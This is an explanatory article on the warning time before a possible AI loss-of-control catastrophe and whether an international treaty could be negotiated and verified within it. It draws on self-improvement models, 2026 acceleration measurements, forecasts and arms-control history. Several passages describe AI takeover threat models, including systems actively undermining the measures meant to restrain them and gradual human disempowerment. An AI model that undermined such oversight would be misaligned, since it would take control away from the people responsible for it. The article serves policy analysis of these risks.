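# Warning time before an AI catastrophe and the feasibility of a treaty

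## What warning time means and how it is counted

Warning time before an AI catastrophe, also called the window, runs from when a government recognizes that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a grave threat to the last date on which an international treaty could still prevent the disaster. Its length matters because a treaty that takes longer than the window cannot help. Diplomats have to agree on a text, governments have to ratify it, and inspectors need equipment and access before any party can trust the others to comply.

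No study measures warning time directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Estimates have to come from indirect evidence, such as models of AI progress and the record of arms control talks, and they are comparable only if they measure the time between the same two events.

### Loss of control and the tools for preventing it

Catastrophe here means a loss of control over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for governments, defines this as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The looser test in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025), is whether humans have lost the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

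A company that cannot reliably shut down one of its models has lost control in the European sense, even if it could still recover by cutting power to the data centre. Under the stricter wording, loss of control comes later, perhaps much later, so the warning time before it is longer.

Experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe will happen. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rated the scenarios only weakly plausible on the evidence, but recommended that governments keep watching the abilities that would make them possible. Warning time therefore means how long there would be if the danger is real, and a sceptic can accept the definitions while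 doubting that it is.

Compute means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation those chips perform. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) explains that compute appeals to treaty designers because advanced training takes many thousands of chips, large numbers of chips are easy to find and count, and only a few firms can make them. Barnett and Scher work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI soon. They concede that compute may become less useful for this purpose, since better algorithms could cut the number of chips a dangerous project needs, and more countries could learn to make their own.

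Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are complying. For AI, that would mostly mean finding the compute and determining what it is being used for, through inspections, records kept on the chips, or both.

Finally, automated AI research is AI systems doing the work of improving AI. If each generation of systems speeds up the building of the next, the process is also called recursive self-improvement. This could shorten the window, because a danger could go from worrying to unstoppable faster than earlier trends would suggest.

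### How far the comparison with weapons of mass destruction goes

People who ask about warning time often have nuclear or biological weapons in mind, and AI resembles these weapons in several ways. The possible harm is on a similar scale. The spread of the technology is also a concern in both cases. Barnett and Scher worry that terrorists or hostile states could use advanced models to build biological weapons, and that each additional frontier developer makes a joint pause harder to arrange. States also have strong reasons to want the technology, since a large lead in AI could upset the military balance.

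It omits two things, the first of which is civilian use. Barnett and Scher point out that the technologies countries agreed to ban mostly offered little immediate gain. AI will probably bring large profits and military advantages well before progress would have to stop. The same data centres serve harmless and dangerous purposes, and an inspector may struggle to tell which is which. The nearest precedents Barnett and Scher cite, the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, are imperfect for that reason.

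The other omission is the danger that may come from the AI system itself. Arms control is designed to influence governments, on the assumption that somebody must decide to use a weapon. A treaty about loss of control also has to cover governments and companies that mean no harm but build something they cannot manage. Threat classification, which means officially placing a danger in a category that triggers powers, budgets or duties, is therefore an uncertain guide to whether a government will address this danger. A government could put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons and use its new powers only against foreign rivals, leaving its own laboratories alone.

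### The dates to keep apart

Six dates matter, and much confusion about "how long we have" comes from running two of them together.

1. First evidence: research results or incidents give good reason to think the danger is real.
2. Official recognition: decision-makers become worried enough to consider drastic steps.
3. Signed agreement: governments put their names to a text, which may enter into force only later.
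4. Working verification: the parties can actually check on each other.
5. Point of no return: people can no longer meaningfully reduce the risk.
6. Visible loss-of-control event: the disaster is plain to everyone.

The dates need not fall in this order. If the point of no return comes before recognition, the window is zero, and the public may not learn this for years. The visible event may also never happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include people passively ceding control to AI systems, as well as systems actively undermining the measures meant to restrain them. A society that cedes control one decision at a time might be unable to date the loss to a single day.

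### Recognition

*Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* (Guest, 2023), a post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines the start of the window without relying on any particular kind of alarm. A risk awareness moment is the point after which the relevant audiences are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". Extreme measures are ones that people would earlier have found unthinkable, or that impose a very heavy burden, such as costs in the hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might need only their leaders to be worried, while national regulation needs people in government, and perhaps the public, to be worried too.

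Guest prefers this to the more familiar term "warning shot", meaning a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could move governments to act. "Warning shot" implies that a dramatic event changes opinion. Guest's term leaves open whether the concern comes from an AI failure or something else, such as a book, and whether it arrives suddenly, gradually or in bursts. This makes it more useful for counting time, because the clock starts when governments become willing to act, and an alarming incident that changes no minds does not start it.

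Recognition may never come, because AI could advance so fast that most people have no chance to revise their views. Guest gives three reasons why even well-informed governments might fail: strong measures may be too hard to put in place quickly, some people will decide that the benefits of AI are worth the risk, and countries that would all gain from a deal may not trust each other to keep it.

Warning time also depends on whose job it is to notice the danger. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* contrasts South Korea's AI Safety Institute, whose mandate includes loss of control, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which focuses mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Governments with such different remits could recognize the danger at quite different times. If a treaty needs both,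 the useful warning time starts only when the second government does so, unless the first can persuade or pay it to negotiate sooner.

### The point of no return

The end of the window is harder to place. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argued that the date to plan around is the day on which the people trying to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before AI systems visibly hold power. Kokotajlo gave three examples:

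- A superhuman system is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker systems have spread through the economy, and so many people are making money from them that slowing down is politically impossible.
- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that no government can be brought to take the risk seriously.

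In each case, a newspaper reader would see nothing that looked like a takeover. Counting the years until the visible disaster therefore overestimates the time available to prevent it. If the disaster is six years away but can be prevented only in the next three, a planner who counts to the disaster believes there is twice as much time as there is.

Kokotajlo allowed that influence might drain away over several years. This matters because a point of no return exists only relative to some means of prevention. A town below a failing dam runs out of time to repair it well before it runs out of time to evacuate. *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS agreement take?*, a Bristol AI Safety Centre follow-up to Guest's work, applies the same reasoning to treaties. CHARTS is Guest's name for a possible agreement between the United States, its allies and China to ban risky training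 runs. Such an agreement could become useless while other ways of reducing the risk still worked, so the paper examines when it would stop being worth pursuing. The window should therefore end on the last date a treaty could work, which may be earlier than Kokotajlo's point of no return.

### The feasibility condition

With both ends fixed, the condition is short:

*negotiation time + time to entry into force + time to build verification < warning time*

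Negotiation time here runs from recognition, so it includes any delay before talks open. The middle term, the time between signature and entry into force, is easy to forget and can be long. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it did not enter into force until April 1997. The condition is only a minimum, because a treaty can arrive in time and still fail if its terms are weak or somebody cheats.

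The time available for a treaty and the time a treaty needs can both change, as an invented example shows. Suppose a treaty stops being useful 36 months after recognition. Talks take 24 months, entry into force another 6, and verification 12 more, so the treaty is ready after 42 months, which is 6 months too late. If engineers had built and tested the monitoring equipment before recognition, verification would take only 4 months, and the treaty would be ready after 34. If nobody had prepared, but all the leading developers dropped to half speed a year after recognition, the remaining 24 months of progress would take 48. The deadline would then move to 60 months after recognition, and the 42-month treaty would be in time.

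| Case | Time needed | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation, no slowdown | 42 months | 36 months | 6 months too late |
| Verification prepared in advance | 34 months | 36 months | 2 months to spare |
| AI progress slowed | 42 months | 60 months | 18 months to spare |

Adding the stages together assumes that each one starts only after the previous one ends, but they can start earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, existed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it now polices. Work done before or during the talks shortens the total time.

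However, the two sides are not independent. Guest notes that the events most likely to cause recognition, such as an AI system causing a serious disaster or looking very powerful, would happen when AI was already close to being able to cause a catastrophe. Governments convinced by such an event may therefore have little time left. Recognition that comes from argument, before any such event, would probably leave a longer window.

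The Bristol follow-up is an early attempt to put numbers on the condition. It estimated a 44% chance that US policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment, and a 60% chance of one by 2026. Its timetable then allows about four years for negotiation, an estimate borrowed from Guest, up to six months for entry into force, and six to twelve months to get oversight working. The paper compares this timetable with the date of "transformative AI", software that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to more than 20%. It also gave a 60–80% chance that economies would become too entangled with AI to regulate it, perhaps two years before that date. It concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of enough time.

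Almost all the optimism in that figure comes from long forecasts, not from its assumptions about diplomacy. The literature review behind it had a median date of 2045 for transformative AI, and its author doubted that it would come soon. On the same assumptions, recognition at the start of 2026 would produce a working treaty in the first half of 2031. If entanglement closes the window two years before transformative AI, the treaty is in time only if transformative AI arrives in 2033 or later.

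Slowing AI down is the obvious way to make up a shortfall, but how much slowing is necessary remains unknown. Barnett and Scher describe an Off Switch, a standing capacity to halt AI development, and propose using it for a short pause of months to years, followed by a moratorium that could last decades. Their agenda lists as an open question how much time the short pause would have to provide for other solutions to be ready. In the invented example, it would have to provide a little over six months, the gap between the time needed and the window. In the real case, both the time needed and the window are unknown.

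How much time a pause gains also depends on who pauses. If only American companies stop, the pause can provide roughly as much time as their lead over Chinese companies, because after that someone else reaches the same level. Barnett and Scher therefore list the size of the American lead as another open question. If it is small, the two countries would probably have to pause together, which would itself require an agreement.

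## Models and forecasts of how long the window would be

Automated AI research is the main reason to expect a short window. Until recently, the pace of progress depended on how fast companies could hire researchers and buy chips. If AI systems take over the research, the workforce grows every time the software improves, because better software gets more work out of the same chips.

### A model of AI improving AI

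Economists have a standard way to write this down. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed amount of compute can do, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The growth rate of *S* is *g*, where

*g = c × E^λ × S^(−β)*

and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find once the easy ones are gone.

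While people do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI systems do all of it on a fixed number of chips. *E* then rises in proportion to *S*, and the equation becomes

*g = c × S^(λ−β)*

If λ is larger than β, each software improvement arrives sooner than the one before. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the same ratio. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows because of diminishing returns when *r* is below 1.

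For example, suppose AI software doubles in quality every four months. At that pace, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 20% less time than the last, they take 4 months, 3.2, 2.6, 2 and so on, and all ten take about 18 months. The two paths are hard to tell apart early on, because after two doublings the faster one is less than a month ahead.

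How much shorter each doubling is than the one before depends on *r*. The table below starts from the same four-month doubling and assumes that λ is 1 and that AI systems do all the research.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 98 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17 months |
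| 2.0 | 29% shorter | 13 months |

Moving *r* from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time from about eight years to about two. Planning would require a quite precise estimate of *r*, which the evidence does not allow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that diminishing returns would probably not prevent runaway improvement, which implies that *r* is probably above 1. But the paper acknowledges that this finding rests on limited data and stylised assumptions. The data also come from years when people did nearly all the research, and the returns may differ when AI systems do it. The paper judges that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

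### Whether compute would hold it back

The simple model counts only labour and leaves out the chips needed to run experiments. A company that suddenly gained a million tireless researchers would still have the same number of chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works out how this changes the condition for runaway growth. The result depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Put in terms of *r* and β, there are three cases:

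- If labour can easily replace compute (σ above 1), growth runs away when *r* is above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, only part of the research effort grows with the software, so *r* has to clear a higher bar. If compute has half the weight in research, *r* has to be above 2.
- If labour and compute each need the other (σ below 1), the supply of chips caps research effort. Growth then runs away only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better.

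A negative β is hard to believe, because a constant number of human researchers would then have been enough to set off an explosion. So if σ is well below 1, software improvements alone probably cannot produce an explosion, and progress would still depend on how fast companies add chips.

The evidence is mixed on whether a software-driven explosion is possible. The little data available suggest it is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. A shortage of training data could also slow progress, more in some fields than in others. Some steps simply take time, and nobody has direct evidence of how much these delays would matter. Developers might avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving one model after its main training instead of starting from scratch.

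### Measurements from 2026

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures relevant to the length of the window. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers track how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

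Anthropic counts a task as "led" by Claude when Claude can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. This is level AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Over 90% of the work was at a level where AI at least collaborated, and none was at AL5. The figure shows how fast the company is handing over its work, but not how much faster the research goes as a result, since the tasks people still do may be the ones that limit its speed.

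METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured speed more directly in an 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi quotes its findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Scores on a broad index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change.

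Staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet overall progress only doubled. Part of the difference is probably because staff overestimated their own gains, and part may be because faster workers still have to wait for other things, such as experiments to finish. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said its understanding had changed several times and it was not confident.

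Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The think tank IFP noted that public data from Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no speed-up as of August 2026. One explanation, which thezvi favours, is that the fastest gains were in models Anthropic had not released. If so, a government watching only public products would have missed the acceleration and recognised any danger later than the company could.

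Another measurement comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives scores for the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

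This is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than it first appears. OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. On the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace would fall back after this one-off catch-up.

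The length of the window depends heavily on which explanation is right. OpenAI reports that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76, and it expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70 to 0.68. That fall would take roughly three years at the old rate, but five or six months at the recent one.

### Forecasts of automated research and superintelligence

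The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give it up. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at almost everything, and could automate all white-collar work. The time between the two milestones is one measure of how long the most dangerous phase would last.

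*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published after METR's report on Anthropic, reported that every forecaster in the group expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. If they are right, the two milestones could easily be months apart.

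The group used several methods to date the SAR:

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
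| Tom Davidson's toy model of a runaway software process | 2027 |
| The group's own full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | median February 2027 |

Several of these methods ignore the further speed-up that automation would bring, which makes them cautious in one respect, but staff may exaggerate their gains. Davidson's toy model also puts superintelligence about a year away if software progress keeps accelerating without more chips, which is disputed. The full model's February date moved later when the group also required the model to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026.

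Other forecasts vary more widely. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions from November 2026 in the newsletter thezvi, reports Lifland's fear that humanity could lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. The newsletter's writer thought a SAR in 2027 less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. IFP cites a simple METR model in which AI systems do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and adds that full automation might only keep progress going at its current rate. In that case, the window after automation would look much like the years before it.

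In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney argues that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice what was happening in the United States and respond, though an algorithmic breakthrough could take it by surprise. This is at best a rough guide to how much time there would be for a treaty, because noticing that a rival is pulling ahead is a smaller step than agreeing that the technology threatens both countries.

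### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The forecasts have moved a lot in a short time. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the reason was new data suggesting that the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5 as they had estimated earlier. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what an automated coder would need to do. He had assumed it would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but cut this to one year after seeing an impressive new model.

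By August, the group's forecast dates had barely changed, and the group was somewhat more confident. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) still acknowledged that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report.

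The agreement among the methods in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on figures from Anthropic. METR's report, the largest single influence on the group's change of mind, covers only Anthropic, and much of its evidence is secret. An error in the information about Anthropic would move several of the estimates in the same direction.

These dates are also hard to convert into warning time. A treaty could become useless before a SAR exists if stolen models or widely known methods made the technology impossible to contain, or it could stay useful until well after if the system stayed secure and its owners were willing to stop. The models also do not estimate when governments will become alarmed, so they do not give a date for the start of the window either.

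Analysts can use the models to see how sharply the remaining time depends on assumptions about bottlenecks and the first few months of acceleration, and to compare two policies under the same assumptions. The models also give a government reason not to count on having many years, even if it has little confidence in any particular date.

### The case for slower progress

People who expect a long warning period often argue from how technologies spread. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, because organisations, rules and habits have to adapt to it. On this view, governments would see many smaller accidents and have time to learn from them.

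Some recent data support a more modest estimate of what AI can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared popular forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google figures on real research work, and found that the tasks AI could complete reliably were much shorter than the forecasts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario projected. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with answers a computer can check, while real work is messier. IFP raises the related possibility that gains in checkable fields such as mathematics will not carry over to problems without a clear right answer.

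Naam's data are evidence against the steepest forecasts, but they include little from Anthropic, which had not released equally detailed figures. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is based on data from Anthropic, so the two findings may differ mainly because they describe different companies.

The feedback loop needs only one company to use AI for its own research in its own data centres, so it could run even if hospitals, courts and factories took 20 years to adopt the technology. Slow spread would therefore guarantee a long window only if AI research itself contained enough messy, hard-to-check work to hold the loop back, or if the danger depended on wide use. Naam's evidence about real research work bears on the first condition, so it is more relevant to the window than figures on general adoption.

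### Loss of influence without an event

Some people worry less about a takeover than about gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly cede decisions to AI, perhaps with no single date on which they lose control. Thezvi finds it useful to speak of a point of no return, but expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course. An OpenAI employee who read Lifland's warning complained that when people say humanity will no longer be "in control", some mean extinction and others mean something closer to gradual disempowerment.

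Forecasts of automated research are little help in estimating when a gradual loss of control would become irreversible. The speed of that loss depends on how widely people use AI and how much they rely on it. Slow adoption would therefore lengthen the window, though it would do little to delay a runaway process inside a company. Governments could have plenty of time to act, but there might be no alarming event to prompt them. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would also miss much of the problem, since people can hand over decisions to models that already exist.

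### How much time a national lead provides

An American pause without China could last only about as long as the American lead, and estimates of that lead depend on what is measured.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, based on public release dates. ChinaTalk's writer adds two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. The article also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead.

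The more useful number for a pause is how long China would take to catch up if the Americans stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP calculated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. Similarly, an estimate from September 2026 put China about six months behind, but found that it would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States stopped, since it would have no new American advances to follow.

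These figures are probably an upper limit on the time available. A government that used the whole lead would end up level with its rival, and few would accept that, so the practical pause is shorter. Three other things could change it:

- Chinese developers appear to be closest to the frontier in coding, ChinaTalk reports, and that is the skill that matters most for automating AI research. An average lead across all abilities may overstate the lead that counts.
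- Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a SAR, and perhaps the model itself. A theft could wipe out most of the lead in a day.
- Early automation could widen the gap, as Delaney notes, because whoever automates research first improves faster. But a country would have to move closer to the danger to gain that extra time.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own and probably stay ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than any lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. They disagree mainly about how long the slowdown has to last. Ten to 14 months might cover a short agreement to freeze development, but is much less than the four years the Bristol paper allowed for negotiating a treaty.

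### How much time company delays provide

Companies can also slow down individually. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

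Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Six weeks is a lot to give up when a competitor is three months behind. But Anthropic continued its other research, which kept producing ideas and experiments for later models, so it could make up most of the lost time.

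A waiting period works differently. A company builds a new model and then holds off using it for AI research for a set time. Each model in the sequence starts contributing later, so the delay recurs at every step. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's estimates assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of acceleration:

| Measure | Delay to the Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
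|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got similar results for superintelligence. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive would greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would add much less time than that.

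Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, so their agreement with Lifland is not an independent check. Lifland also describes the figures as medians of very wide distributions. They are more reliable for ranking the measures than for estimating how many days each would gain. In the model, delaying one training run gains very little time, while a rule that slows every cycle of the feedback loop gains weeks or months.

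## How long governments took to recognise earlier weapons and hazards

The main evidence about when governments will become alarmed comes from earlier dangers. For some of these, historians can date both when scientists or analysts had good reason to worry and when governments began to respond.

| Case | First evidence | Official recognition | First attempt at international control | Evidence to recognition | Recognition to control |
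|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | December 1938: discovery of fission | October 1939: Roosevelt receives the Einstein letter | June 1946: Baruch Plan, which failed | 10 months | 6 years 8 months |
| Ozone loss | June 1974: hypothesis that CFC gases destroy ozone | 1978: US ban on most CFC sprays; March 1985: Vienna Convention | September 1987: Montreal Protocol | 4 years in the US, 11 internationally | 9 years from the US ban, 2.5 from Vienna |
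| Arab-Israeli war of 1973 | May 1973: Israeli commanders expect an attack | October 6, 1973: hours before the attack | None: the war began that day | 5 months | No time |

The recognition dates are partly a matter of judgement, as the two entries for ozone show. The three cases are useful mainly for seeing what delayed governments, and are too few to yield an average that anyone should apply to AI.

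### Nuclear weapons

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon saw that a splitting atom might release enough neutrons to split others, and that the chain reaction could power a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Albert Einstein signed it on August 2, 1939, and it reached Roosevelt in October, after war had broken out in Europe.

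Roosevelt set up a committee, whose first grant was $6,000. American officials committed themselves to a serious effort only in late 1941, after British scientists had calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium rather than tonnes. Ten months therefore understates the first lag, since nearly three years passed between the discovery of fission and a decision to spend substantial money.

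The work then moved quickly. The US Army took it over in 1942 as the Manhattan Project and tested a bomb in July 1945. Washington saw the bomb as a weapon that an enemy might get first, so it tried to build one sooner. Few people in government supported controlling the technology. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr tried to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready, but they refused. The original reason for the race was the fear of a German bomb, and the project continued even after Allied investigators found, by the end of that year, that Germany was nowhere near having one.

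Governments first seriously considered international control of atomic weapons after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been destroyed. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy, and on June 14 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to it. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mining. It would inspect freely, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

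The Soviet Union instead wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls set up afterwards, and suspected that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. The talks were deadlocked by the end of 1946. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, just over three years after Baruch's speech, and the two countries did not agree to stop testing in the atmosphere until 1963. A treaty on AI could run into the same dispute over who goes first, since one side is likely to be ahead when talks begin.

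How far the lesson about racing applies to AI depends on what a government thinks the danger is. An uncontrollable AI system would threaten the country that owns it in a way that a bomb does not, so a government that feared losing control of its own AI would have a reason to hold back that Roosevelt never had. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of power has no such reason. President Trump clearly took the second view in his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*, he mocked predictions that AI could kill everyone and described competition with China as a race that the United States was leading "by a lot" and had to win.

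### The ozone layer

Governments delayed restricting the gases that damaged the ozone layer because of doubt about the science and the cost of giving the gases up. They never regarded the gases as weapons, and nobody raced to make more of them for strategic reasons.

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. This layer shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs are stable enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where strong sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

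Nobody had yet observed the ozone loss that Molina and Rowland predicted, and the companies that made CFCs disputed the prediction. The United States nevertheless banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps, but other uses continued. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFC use.

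Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. This was the "ozone hole". A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as possible errors. The Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in CFC production, followed in September 1987, 28 months after the British paper and 13 years after the hypothesis.

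The alarming discovery of the ozone hole clearly sped up the agreement, but other factors helped. Diplomats already had a convention to which they could attach a protocol, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits in 1986. Governments signed before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Research flights over Antarctica gathered the strongest evidence that same autumn, but the results came out after the signing.

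The ozone protocol is probably the most encouraging precedent for AI, because governments acted on incomplete evidence while scientists still disagreed, but its timetable is much less encouraging. If an equally clear alarm about AI came at the end of 2026, 28 months would run to spring 2029. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A treaty might still do some good after that milestone, but it would arrive late in the most dangerous period. Ozone damage was also slow and, over decades, reversible, so a protocol that came 13 years after the first warning could still work. Nobody knows whether an AI treaty could work after a delay that long.

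### The war that Israel had expected in May

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Israel's leaders had signs of an attack well beforehand but discounted them until the last hours. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), a study of why intelligence failures recur, gives part of the reason. Israeli commanders had thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers who played down the danger, and in October he failed to persuade his colleagues.

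American analysts did no better. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes the official post-mortem, which called their work "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Betts attributes much of the failure to a habit of setting aside new warning signs because they contradicted earlier reports that had judged war unlikely.

This case differs from the other two because a surprise attack develops over weeks and a technology over years. But it shows that recognition of a threat can weaken. Israeli commanders were less alert in October than in May because an earlier warning had seemed mistaken.

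### Why warnings do not lead to action

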